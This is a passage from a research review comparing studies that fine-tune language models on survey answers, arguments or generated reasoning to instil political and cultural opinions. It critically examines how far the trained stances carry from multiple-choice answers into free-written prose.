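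The differences also went in the expected partisan direction. For each answer, Törnberg and colleagues subtracted the share of Republicans who had chosen it from the share of Democrats. In every run of every model, the copy with the Democratic audience scored higher on average. But the average difference was small, roughly 2 to 4.5 percentage points when calculated from their estimates of how far the models moved under the main training settings, even though the questions were selected because the parties disagree about them. Many of the changed answers evidently moved in no clear partisan direction.

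They also ran a stricter test of transfer than Jo's, removing every question in one broad area, such as economic policy, from the training data and then testing on that area. Qwen's two copies still disagreed on about 40% of questions and kept between two-thirds and somewhat over four-fifths of their partisan lean, depending on the prompt format. Mistral leaned consistently only on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS gave different answers, but the direction varied with the area and the format. Each area had 8 to 48 test questions, so the results for single areas are rough.

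Törnberg and colleagues scored only the selected option and did not ask their models for essays. They acknowledge that multiple-choice attitudes are one of several forms of political behaviour. Their pairs of models would suit a test of prose much better than Jo's model, since the two copies in each pair started out identical and learned to take different sides.

### Ratings that the explanation contradicts

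*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) collected prose from models after training that contained no politics. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to answer "What's your favorite sports team?" with the names of 98 teams from coastal American states, and another with 99 teams from the South. Terry then asked each copy for nine political ratings from 0 to 9, such as its support for gay marriage or for the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

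The coastal and Southern models gave similar ratings, although Terry had expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative. Both rated the right to bear arms higher than the untrained model did, but both also gave ratings in favor of abortion. The untrained model had put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the trained models spread theirs widely. The trained models sometimes rated gay marriage 1, while the untrained model almost always rated it 9.

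Terry took the ratings that differed most from the untrained model's, inserted each into the conversation as if the model had just given it, asked why, and sampled 50 explanations. A language model sorted the explanations into types. After a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended its opposition, sometimes wrote that it should have answered 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right. Other explanations dodged the question or made no sense, and the coastal model gave more of the nonsensical ones.

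Terry supplied the ratings, so the models often had to explain a number that they would rarely have given. Their explanations therefore don't establish that the training changed the ratings but left the old opinions in the prose. The trained models also wrote confused explanations for ratings that the untrained model shares, which suggests that the training did general damage. Terry suggests another possibility, that the models may only have learned to express opinions. The untrained model usually began its explanations by denying that it had any, whereas every training example stated a preference outright. A third copy trained on, say, favourite colours would help to separate these possibilities, but Terry did not train one.

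The experiment shows that a model can give a rating and then immediately write an explanation that takes the opposite side, even though the rating is in its context.

### Models that describe their own choices

In other experiments, training on choices alone did change what a model wrote about itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky or cautious decisions, and the models could then report which tendency they had. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on risky choices that described its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries as "Risk-seeking", though no training example had included such a description.

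*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model may have some access to its own tendencies, or that training it to choose risk may also have made it more likely to call itself risk-seeking. Either way, training on selected options changed the model's words, which Jo's survey training did not visibly do.

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk experiment with Gemma-2-9B, and all of the trained model's answers to held-out questions about itself matched its training. But their sample questions are closed or nearly so: they ask the model to pick "risk" or "safety" in one word, to say in one word how it behaves with lotteries, or to rate its appetite for risk from 0 to 100. The answers don't show how far training changed the model's free writing, because a model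 could call itself risk-seeking and still write a careful essay on why most people should avoid gambling with their savings.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that they could reproduce the training's full effect by adding one steering vector, a fixed set of numbers, to the model's internal activations. The same vector is added whatever the prompt, so it would be present when the model writes prose as well as when it picks an option. This may explain how a trait learned from picking options can appear in free writing. The effect of training on national survey averages probably can't be reproduced with one vector, because hundreds of questions on different issues each need their own adjustment. Training on one party's answers may fall somewhere in between.

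Plunkett and colleagues studied preferences that were much harder to put into words. They invented 100 decision-makers, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two condos. For each decision-maker they drew five random weights between −100 and 100, which set how much features such as ceiling height counted for or against an option. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per decision-maker without showing them the weights. On new choices the models followed the weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the intended weights and those that best explained the models' choices.

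Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models, in fresh conversations, how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing as Macbeth or one of the others. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with only 0.10 and −0.01 for the untrained models. The trained models weren't guessing from common sense, because the weights were random and a preference for small condos and low ceilings was as likely as the reverse. Still, the models described their new preferences much less accurately than they acted on them, and a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation.

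Plunkett and colleagues narrowed that gap with a second round of training, in which they gave the models the correct weights for 50 of the decision-makers as examples of accurate reports. On the other 50, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to adding reasons to bare answers, and it helped on decision-makers whose reasons the models had not been trained on. Unlike model-written rationales for survey answers, however, these reasons were known to be true, because the weights had generated the choices. The reports were also lists of numbers given in the role of a named character, which is quite different from an essay in the model's own voice.

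### Forced choices and open questions

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) changed Llama 3.1 8B's preferences across a wide range of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty. They showed the model two outcomes at a time and trained it to choose A or B in the same proportions as a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger Llama model voted six times, each time playing an American with a profile drawn from census data. The trained model matched the assembly's majority on 90.6% of test questions, up from 73.2% before training.

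Mazeika and colleagues present this as generalisation to new scenarios, but they describe splitting the data by question, and each question is a pair of outcomes. Their 10,196 training questions use only 373 outcomes, so each outcome appears in about 55 questions on average. A model that has learned where the assembly ranks each outcome can answer a new pair without learning anything about a new issue. The score shows that the model filled in a ranking from partial comparisons, which is easier than the task Törnberg and colleagues set by leaving out whole policy areas.

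Mazeika and colleagues' evidence that the model's political bias fell also comes from forced choices between policy proposals. Their only measure based on free text is one they call utility maximisation. The model gets an open question, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and the score is the share of replies that name the option its forced choices rank highest. That share was 36.6% before training and 30.0% after, and they interpret this as utility maximisation being mostly preserved. But the share would also have dropped if training had changed the forced choices and left the open replies as they were. A direct test would compare the open replies with the assembly's preferences, which this score doesn't do.

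Their training also discouraged changes in the model's prose. A second loss term penalised the model whenever its internal activations on ordinary instructions and replies moved away from the original model's. This term was meant to preserve the model's general abilities, but it would also tend to keep opinions out of free writing. Developers who use similar safeguards with survey data should expect less transfer into prose for that reason alone.

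### How far bare answers reach, and why the studies differ

Training on bare answers clearly transfers to unseen questions in the trained format, the first step of transfer. It also reaches issues left out of training, although in the partisan experiment it did so consistently in only one of three model families. The evidence for the second step, another closed format, is weaker. The models that Bozoukov and colleagues trained could give themselves a number for risk, and those of Plunkett and colleagues could report weights, but GPT-OSS lost part of its partisan lean when only the instructions and answer format changed. The evidence for the third step is short self-descriptions and the ambiguous score from Mazeika and colleagues. The only evidence for the fourth step, essays, is Jo's replies on two policy issues, and no one scored which side they took.

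Model size may help explain why Jo saw no change while others did, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. Jo's model had a billion parameters, and the models that described their own choices were much larger. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, in models without any preference training, open replies agree with forced choices more often as models get larger, more than 60% of the time in the largest. Training on choices may therefore affect a bigger model's prose more. But GPT-4o-mini reported its weights almost as well as GPT-4o, and the smallest of the three main models in the partisan experiment changed its answers the most.

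The consistency of the trained trait seems a better explanation. Every record in the risk experiment favoured the same kind of option, so one word could describe the trait. Jo's records held the averaged answers of a divided country on over a thousand questions, and it is hard to say what stance a model should learn from them. If so, training on one party's answers should change prose more than training on national averages, even in a small model and without rationales. That would weaken the case for rationales in party models, where the data are already one-sided, and strengthen it for data where the pattern behind the answers is hard to see.

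The type of question also matters. "Do you prefer risk or safety?" is close to a general version of the training question, while an essay on the death penalty, unlike a one-word answer, gives a model room to present both sides, as chat models often do. The positive results all come from questions that demanded a short verdict, and the only question that invited a full reply showed no effect. A model might give such a verdict and still write an essay as balanced as before, in which case training on bare answers would have carried the stance only as far as the third step.

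The partisan models make it fairly easy to test whether training on bare answers changes free writing. A researcher could have each pair of copies write essays on a few dozen policy issues, including some from the area left out of training, and have a judge who doesn't know which copy wrote which essay mark the side each one takes. Because the average partisan lean in the copies' picked options was small, each copy would need to write hundreds of essays. Comparing these with essays from a third copy, trained on the same options with written reasons attached, would show whether the reasons have any further effect.

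## Arguments and survey answers trained as separate examples

Researchers who train answers and reasons as separate examples, as Hsieh and colleagues did with their two-task loss, can leave out either kind to see what the other does alone. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *From Values to Opinions*, using models trained to have a given set of values. They wanted to predict a group's opinions on many issues from a short description of what its members care about.

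Each description, or value profile, has ten scores from 1 to 6, one for each basic value in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The values include security, tradition, power and benevolence (care for the people one is close to). Kang and colleagues sorted 54,763 respondents to the European Social Survey into 100 clusters with similar values and averaged the scores in each cluster. Adding the averages of 28 countries gave them 128 profiles. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, towards each profile using arguments only, questionnaire answers only, or both.

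### How Kang and colleagues built the examples

Both kinds of example come from the same collection of short arguments. Each entry has a conclusion ("We should abandon the use of school uniform"), a stance for or against it, a premise that gives the reason, and labels for the values the premise expresses. For example, the premise that uniforms cost more than many parents can afford has the label "security".

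To make an argument example for a given profile, Kang and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Look up the profile's score for each value on the argument's label.
2. Take the lowest of these scores.
3. If it is 3 or higher, write a target that begins "I would say" and continues with the argument. If it is below 3, begin the same target with "I would not say".

The method assumes that people are unlikely to make an argument that appeals to something they care little about. One profile printed in the paper scores 4.2 for tradition, 3.4 for stimulation, 3.1 for security, and below 3 for the other seven values. The model for this profile therefore learns that it would make the argument about the cost of uniforms, but would not argue for gender-neutral language on the ground that it avoids giving offence. The premise about offence is labelled with conformity and universalism, for which the profile's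 scores are 2.9 and 2.7.

In an answer example, the prompt contains the whole argument, and the model rates it on a six-point scale from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". The correct answer is the profile's score for the labeled value, rounded at random so that 5.2 becomes 5 in 80% of cases and 6 in the rest. An argument with two labels produces two examples, which may have different answers.

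These targets give a one-sentence reason before each number, so the "answers only" models learned from reasons too. For the uniform argument, the usual target calls security "a little important to me" and then gives 3 as the answer. The reason never argues about uniforms, but it names a value and states how much the model should care about it. With the argument examples, the model has to work out both itself.

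The argument examples also contain little information about the profile. All 128 argument-only models trained on the same arguments, and their data differ only in which targets contain the word "not". That word is a small part of the loss when the rest of the target is a sentence or two. A profile with seven scores below 3 will also get "not" in most of its examples, a pattern the model can learn without considering the argument.

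Training raises the probability of the whole target, so a model also learns to write out arguments that its profile rejects, and the loss never makes those arguments less probable elsewhere. Kang and colleagues suggest the milder criticism that a choice between "would say" and "would not say" is too coarse to teach a profile, whereas the answer examples have six levels. Either way, poor results from these argument examples are weak evidence against training on arguments in general.

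### Errors on three kinds of closed question

Kang and colleagues tested the models on a standard questionnaire about values, on 123 European Social Survey questions about trust, well-being, politics and democracy, and on 500 descriptions of behavior in everyday situations, for which the model had to say whether it would behave the same way. They rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1 and measured the mean squared error. For comparison, they gave LLaMA and ChatGPT, without fine-tuning, the profile and a definition of each value in the prompt.

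| Test | Arguments only | Answers only | Both | LLaMA with the profile in its prompt | ChatGPT with the profile in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value questionnaire | 0.182 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.189 | 0.146 |
| Opinions | 0.174 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.137 | 0.169 |
| Behaviour | 0.137 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.127 |

Training on arguments alone did poorly on all three tests. On the value questionnaire, it typically missed by about two points on the six-point scale, about as bad as prompting LLaMA, while the other two kinds of training missed by about one point. On opinions and behaviour, it did worse than prompting. Kang and colleagues did not test an untrained LLaMA without a profile, so it is unclear whether the arguments changed the model's choices a little or not at all.

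The answer examples have an advantage on the value questionnaire because both use the same six-point scale. A low error is also easy to get there. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a model that always chose the middle of the scale would have an error between 0.03 and 0.08 on the three profiles printed in the paper. Prompted LLaMA does much worse, probably because it rates most of the questionnaire's flattering descriptions as like itself. In the printed sample it answers 5, 5 and 4, while the trained model answers 3, 4 and 2. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to use lower numbers, which would help with almost any of these profiles. Testing each model against another group's profile would show how much, but Kang and colleagues report no such test.

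The low scores look suspicious. Benevolence scores 2.1, 1.6 and 1.5 in the three printed profiles, where 1 is supposed to mean that a value isn't important at all. Large groups of Europeans are unlikely to care so little about the people close to them. The European Social Survey numbers its answers in the other direction, with 1 for "very much like me", so Kang and colleagues may have read the scale backwards. This wouldn't invalidate the comparison on the value questionnaire, which works with any target scores. But it would make the opinion and behaviour results hard to interpret, because the models would have learned the reverse of each group's values and then had to predict that group's real opinions.

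The answer-only and combined models have the same average error on opinions, but they differ widely on two topics. Adding arguments lowered the error on the politics questions from 0.210 to 0.139 and raised it on the questions about democracy from 0.052 to 0.140. Perhaps arguments about public policy help more with questions about immigration and government than with rating how important free elections are to a democracy. ChatGPT had the lowest error of any model on politics (0.106), but this score makes it look better than it was, because Kang and colleagues left out the roughly 30% of questions it declined to answer.

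The combined model barely beat prompted LLaMA on behaviour, and the improvement was statistically significant for only two of the ten values. So adding arguments to the answers gave a clear gain on the value questionnaire, a very small gain on behaviour and no average gain on opinions.

### Whether the written arguments fit the profile

Kang and colleagues also tested short free answers, where one would expect the argument-trained models to do best. They drew 40 profiles at random and two conclusions for each. Every model stated whether it agreed with the conclusion and then explained why. Each argument was paired with one from LLaMA, which had the profile in its prompt. Three annotators, from a group of ten graduate students who had studied Schwartz's theory, picked the argument that better reflected the profile or chose "I don't know". Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa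 of 0.54.

The combined model won most often. The argument-only and answer-only models won about equally often, but the argument-only model lost more, so training a model to write arguments did not make its arguments fit the profile any better than training it to rate them did. The answer-only model often tied because its arguments resembled those of prompted LLaMA. The combined model lost more often than the answer-only model because, according to Kang and colleagues, it sometimes based its argument on one value in the profile and overlooked the others.

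It matters for transfer whether the training changed the side a model took or only the reasons it gave, and the annotators' choices don't separate the two. Kang and colleagues gave the models the conclusion that assisted suicide should be a crime, for a profile high in tradition. Prompted LLaMA, the answer-only model and the combined model all agreed with it. LLaMA wrote that killing someone is not a good idea, the answer-only model called assisted suicide a form of murder, and the combined model appealed to the law. An annotator could reasonably prefer the combined model's response for its reason alone.

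In two other printed examples for the same profile, the combined model took the opposite side to LLaMA. It defended school uniforms because they make students feel equal, and it opposed a ban on human cloning because cloning could help people who need organs. Neither reason has much to do with tradition, and the second seems to come from benevolence, which scores only 2.1 in that profile. These are a few selected outputs, but they show that the model can change sides and give a reason that doesn't fit its training. A count of how often each model changed sides would have been more informative than the win rates.

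### Survey answers mixed with stories about norms

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) base their main measure in *From Surveys to Narratives* on checking each model against other groups' targets. They start from answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes to matters such as family, religion and politics, and test whether descriptive text helps a model learn a culture that the answers describe poorly. For each of ten cultures they trained an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged.

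The additional text came from Wikipedia articles about each culture and from NormAd, a collection of short stories about everyday behaviour, each with the social background, a rule of thumb and an explanation. In one story, Elena texts before visiting her friend Tom and asks whether she should leave at a certain time, and the question is whether this is socially acceptable in the United Kingdom. The explanations give reasons for judgements about manners, not for survey answers, and the stories and survey items are separate examples in the training set.

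Adilazuarda and colleagues tested the adapters on 68,607 texts from 59 datasets, most of which ask whether a text is offensive, hateful or abusive to speakers of a given language. The prompts ask for a label "without explanation", so the test contains no free writing. They scored the labels with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and then calculated a score called C-DIST from the results:

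$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

$n$ is the number of cultures, and $M_{j,i}$ is the F1 score of culture $j$'s adapter on culture $i$'s texts. For each culture, the formula divides the score of its own adapter by the best score that any adapter achieved on the same texts, then averages the ten results. If the Korean adapter scores 30 on Korean texts and the best adapter scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75 to the average. The average is 1 when every culture's own adapter scores best on that culture's texts.

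| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| NormAd alone | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adding NormAd to the survey raised the score by 0.13 for Llama and by 0.02 for the other two models. Adilazuarda and colleagues say both text sources improved the score consistently, but Wikipedia slightly lowered it for Gemma and Qwen. Using all three sources gave Gemma and Qwen their lowest scores in the table and removed the whole gain for Llama. The researchers don't explain this drop. They trained with a single random seed, so differences of 0.02 may be noise.

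C-DIST is also a flawed measure of how distinct the adapters are, because ten identical adapters would tie for the best score on every set of texts and give a perfect total of 1. A rise can therefore mean that the adapters have become more alike. Adilazuarda and colleagues' normalised scores for Llama suggest that this explains a good part of the gain. After training on the survey alone, an adapter reached on average 76% of the best score on its own culture's texts and 72% on other cultures' texts. With NormAd added, these averages rose to about 88% and 80%. The matching adapter's advantage grew from about 4 points to about 8, but the adapters also did much better on cultures they had not trained on.

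Adapters still rarely score highest on their own culture's texts. With the survey alone, the Spanish adapter had the highest score on eight of the ten sets of texts, and the Arabic adapter scored only 42% as high as the Spanish one on Arabic texts. After NormAd was added, only the Spanish adapter came first on its own culture's texts.

The gains in plain accuracy are also limited to Llama. Adding NormAd to the survey data raised Llama's F1 score from 29.6 to 40.9, while Gemma's rose from 39.2 to 40.0 and Qwen's fell from 48.1 to 47.7. Without fine-tuning, Gemma scored 40.4 and Qwen 49.1, so neither gained from any of the combinations with the survey.

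Some of the differences between trained and untrained models come from how well they follow instructions. Before training, 21.2% of Llama's replies were invalid, for example because it repeated the text it had to classify. Training on the survey reduced this to 10.8%, and adding NormAd reduced it to 8.9%. The scoring program gives an invalid reply a default label, so a model can gain points just by answering in the right format. This can't explain most of the jump in Llama's F1 score after NormAd was added, since the share of invalid replies fell by only two points. Survey training alone roughly halved the invalid replies but left the F1 score no higher than the untrained model's 30.0, so the model evidently learned how to answer without learning much about what counts as offensive.

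After training on the NormAd stories alone, 72% of Llama's replies and 83% of Gemma's to the MMLU knowledge questions were invalid, compared with none before. Adding the survey items to the training data brought both figures back to zero. A model trained only on prose can stop picking an option when given a multiple-choice question, and a forced-choice test of its opinions would then underestimate what it learned. The same problem may partly explain the poor results of Kang and colleagues' argument-only models, although the paper doesn't report how often those models failed to give a usable answer.

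Adilazuarda and colleagues' results give some support to adding text to survey answers, but the text was about norms, and the results measured how well models label offensive language. A model could get better at that without changing its position on any issue in the survey. It is also unclear whether the stories helped because of their content or because they added more data, since no adapter was trained on equally long text unrelated to the culture.

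### Swiss candidates' comments, tested in prose

Unlike these two studies, Stammbach and colleagues used reasons that people had written for their own positions, and evaluated the model's free-text output. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 92,986 of the smartvote comments, on 203 political issues, and tested it on 14 issues that appeared only in the 2023 questionnaire, again naming a party in each prompt.

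They compared plain supervised fine-tuning with a method called ORPO, which also trains on rejected examples. For each comment, the rejected example was a comment on the same issue in the same language by a candidate from a different party. ORPO adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{\text{odds of the chosen comment}}{\text{odds of the rejected comment}}$$

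The odds of a comment with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is 0.69 when the model gives both comments the same probability, and it falls towards zero as the chosen comment becomes much more probable than the other. This loss is a better way to use unwanted arguments than Kang and colleagues' "I would not say", because it makes those arguments less probable instead of training the model to write them.

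The method has a weakness as a measure of stance, because the second term pushes two parties' comments apart even when they agree on an issue. The model can then lower the loss only by learning how each party talks or which reasons it prefers. A party may want this from a model that speaks for it, but differences between the parties' texts don't necessarily reflect different positions.

Stammbach and colleagues used three measures. The first was the vocabulary overlap between texts for different parties, calculated as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts. The average overlap was 0.24 with ORPO, about half that of ChatGPT 3.5 without examples in its prompt. Supervised fine-tuning and ChatGPT with examples had about 30% less overlap than ChatGPT without them. This measure shows how varied the texts are, but not whether each one takes its party's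 side.

They also compared the generated comments with real ones using MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of machine-written texts resembles human-written texts. A higher score means a closer resemblance.

| Model | MAUVE on the unseen issues |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3, supervised fine-tuning | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 with examples in the prompt | 0.49 |
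| Llama 3, ORPO | 0.64 |

Training on comments clearly taught the model to write comments like the candidates', but length, tone and vocabulary all affect the score. In the printed examples, ChatGPT's typical reply opens with "Yes" and restates the question, so it would not look like a candidate's remark even if its politics were accurate. A handful of examples in the prompt beat supervised fine-tuning on tens of thousands of comments, which also suggests that much of the score depends on format.

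Human judgement is the best evidence in the study that the stance itself carried over. A Swiss annotator with a political science degree compared pairs of generated comments with real ones and chose the generated comment that better matched the real ones and the party's known position. The ORPO model won about 60% of its comparisons. To check these judgements, Stammbach and colleagues judged 40 comments with the help of a Swiss mayor. The annotator agreed with them at a kappa of 0.55, or 0.84 excluding ties.

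They then sorted the ORPO model's 68 decided comparisons by the reason for the verdict. The model won 21 (60%) of the 35 in which the losing comment was inaccurate, but only 44% of the 27 in which the losing comment was less nuanced. So its advantage came from getting the party's position right more often, although chance could easily produce a split of 21 wins to 14 losses. The instruction to match the real comments also let style influence the verdicts.

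The printed example is a question on whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities. ChatGPT answered yes for all four large parties, in nearly the same words. For the centre-left SP, the ORPO model wrote that equal opportunities are the foundation of the state. For the right-wing SVP, it wrote that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution, and for the centre-right FDP, that the cantons are responsible for schools. The FDP answer is a recognisable objection, but the reader has to infer which side the party is on, and it doesn't show whether the party would tick "rather no" or "no".

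Stammbach and colleagues could have removed this uncertainty by giving the trained models the questionnaire, as they did with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had to answer smartvote's 30 short-form questions with "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" or "no", and 7 of the 12 candidates closest to it came from the Green Liberals or their youth wing. The study therefore shows that written opinions transferred fairly well to unseen issues, but not whether the models' questionnaire answers changed too.

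The smartvote data would also allow a better version of Kang and colleagues' comparison. Researchers could train one model on the candidates' answers, another on their comments and a third on both, then test all three on choices and prose. The comments would be the reasons real candidates gave for their own answers, which neither Kang and colleagues nor Adilazuarda and colleagues had.

### Related work with parties and parliaments

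*Llama meets EU* (2024) includes the test that is missing from the Swiss study. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Chat on speeches by members of five groups in the European Parliament, from the left to the far right, rewritten as answers to questions. They then gave each adapted model a voting-advice questionnaire, EUANDI, and compared its answers with those of the model before fine-tuning and those of the party. The training data contains no questionnaire answers, so any movement towards the party's answers has to come from the speeches. The study doesn't test free writing, however, so the two studies cover different halves of the problem on different data.

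*ParliaBench* (2025) fine-tuned several models on speeches from the British parliament and scored the speeches they generated, including on how well each one matched its party. It concludes that models learn a party's language when the training data contain clear stylistic signals, and that the score depends mainly on how much data a party has and how coherent its ideology is. A model that had learned to sound like a party would be expected to score high on this match, whether or not it had also learned the party's positions. The paper notes that its measures distinguish between parties and between political orientations, but a party's vocabulary alone could be enough for that.

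Even a questionnaire may give an incomplete picture of a model's choices. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave smartvote questions to 66 models, which came out to the left of the Swiss parliament's centre, much as ChatGPT had. The researchers also gave nine models the official booklets for Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. The models' political lean depended on whether it was measured by questionnaire or by referendum votes. Two of the nine voted no on 83 to 94% of the referendums, whichever political direction the proposal came from. Some models also changed their answers with the language of the question, and consistency between languages ranged from 50% to 98%. A party model that gave the right smartvote answers in German could therefore still vote against its party in a referendum or answer differently in French, so referendum votes and answers in other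 languages would need separate tests.

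## Reasoning written before each survey answer

A model that learns answers and arguments from separate examples may choose an option that its argument doesn't support. Putting the rationale first in each training record links the two, because the model writes its reasons before it chooses an option. Four recent studies trained models to answer survey questions this way, and three of them also trained models on the same answers without reasoning. Most of the studies also used GRPO, which needs no example rationales.

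### How GRPO trains a model to reason

Supervised fine-tuning needs a rationale to copy, and most surveys don't contain one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) gets round this by letting the model write its own. Training needs only a question and its correct option, and it repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of outputs for the same question, often 8 or 16, each with some reasoning and a final letter.
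2. A program gives each output a reward. In the simplest version this is 1 if the letter is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the output did compared with the rest of its group.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it in outputs with a negative one.

The advantage of output $i$ is

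$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 outputs pick the correct letter, each of these gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other 12 gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or none are, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that question.

In supervised fine-tuning, a long rationale reduces the answer letter's share of the loss. GRPO instead reinforces whatever reasoning led to correct letters, with no fixed text to copy. But if the reward depends only on the letter, an output that argues for one side and then picks the other still gets the full reward when the letter is correct. GRPO also needs the model to get some answers right before training, so it can't easily teach a stance that the model never takes.

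### Three sources of reasoning for group opinions

Zhang and colleagues trained a single model for all groups and named the group in each prompt. For OpinionQA, they trained on 77,000 question-group pairs and tested on 9,000 pairs whose questions were not in the training set. For Value Kaleidoscope, where the model judges whether a value supports or opposes an act, they trained on 174,000 examples and tested on 22,000. They compared four kinds of training against prompting an untrained model to reason step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

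| Training | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama 3 8B | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen2.5 7B | OpinionQA, Llama 3 8B | OpinionQA, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted to reason | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Answers only | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Value Kaleidoscope's own reasons, then the answer | 78.7 | 79.4 | – | – |
| Synthetic reasons, then the answer | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| GRPO | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

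Training on bare answers accounts for most of the improvement, about 14 points on OpinionQA for both models. Adding synthetic reasons then lowered the score by 1.9 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. GRPO scored higher than training on bare answers, by 4.6 points for Llama but only 0.8 for Qwen.

The Qwen comparison is also uneven because Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on the Instruct version, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, but ran supervised fine-tuning on the base version. Both Llama runs started from the same base model, so the Llama results are better evidence for GRPO.

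The reasons supplied with Value Kaleidoscope helped slightly, by 1.6 points for Llama and 0.6 for Qwen. They are labeled human-written, but GPT-4 generated them, so this result doesn't show that people write better training rationales than models do. These reasons are 20 to 40 tokens long, compared with 100 to 200 for the synthetic ones.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that this length explains why synthetic reasons did worse than no reasons. In their averaged loss, a one-token answer gets 2 to 5% of the weight after a short reason but only 0.5 to 1% after a long one. They did not test this explanation, for example by giving the answer more weight.

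The Llama model's errors on OpinionQA seem to come mostly from its reasoning rather than from the final letter. In a separate check, a second model read that reasoning and correctly inferred the Llama model's answer 94.6% of the time. The Llama model gets about 34% of the questions wrong, but only about 5% of its letters disagree with its reasoning, so at least 29 of the 34 points of error must come from reasoning that supports the wrong option. If the long rationales did dilute something, it was probably the few words that decide which side an argument takes, and giving the final letter more weight wouldn't help much with that.

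The way Zhang and colleagues made the synthetic reasons offers another explanation. GPT-4.1 Mini reasoned in a group member's voice on the questions it got right, but on the rest it explained why the correct option was popular in the group. The training data for a single model therefore mix personal opinion with commentary on public opinion. The larger GPT-4.1 got only 66% of the test items right, so GPT-4.1 Mini probably had to be given the answer for a third or more of the training items. Its explanations for those items are likely to be its least reliable, because it had predicted the group's view wrongly.

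Synthetic reasons look better on balanced accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues also report. This measure averages the score over the answer options, so a model can't do well just by favouring a common one. On OpinionQA, synthetic reasons raised Qwen's balanced accuracy from 60.5 to 65.6 but lowered Llama's from 67.5 to 64.2. On Value Kaleidoscope, they raised it slightly for both models. The reasons may have made some models less likely to default to a common option, even though those models got fewer answers right overall.

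GRPO also needed fewer training examples. With Llama, it matched the accuracy of the other methods using 10 to 20% of the examples on Value Kaleidoscope and 25 to 30% on OpinionQA, probably because the model makes 16 attempts at each example. This helps with survey data, where questions are scarce, but GRPO takes much more computation per example.

### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

Zhang and colleagues measured rationale-answer consistency by showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet a question and a model's reasoning, but not the group or the final answer. Claude picked the option that the reasoning best supported. The score is the percentage of 1,000 examples from each dataset in which Claude's pick matched the model's answer. On OpinionQA, Llama scored 79.1% before training, 94.6% after training on synthetic reasons and 70.3% after GRPO.

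The most accurate model therefore wrote the least consistent reasoning. Zhang and colleagues argue that GRPO encourages a model to consider several viewpoints, which makes its conclusion harder to infer. On Value Kaleidoscope, Claude chose "neither" for 58.6% of the inconsistent examples, although "neither" is correct for only 15.9% of items. They also read 20 inconsistent examples, and all contained balancing phrases such as "on the other hand".

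But GRPO didn't lower consistency on Value Kaleidoscope. The score was 77.1% before training and 77.3% after, so the balanced reasoning there may be how Llama already wrote. Consistency dropped on OpinionQA, which the paper didn't analyse in the same way.

One of their examples looks more like a contradiction than balance. Llama was asked whether the value of autonomy supports pulling a lever that diverts a trolley, killing one person to save several. It wrote that the person who would die did not consent, then concluded that autonomy supports the act "with some reservations". But it answered "oppose", which the dataset counts as correct, so GRPO would give this output full reward.

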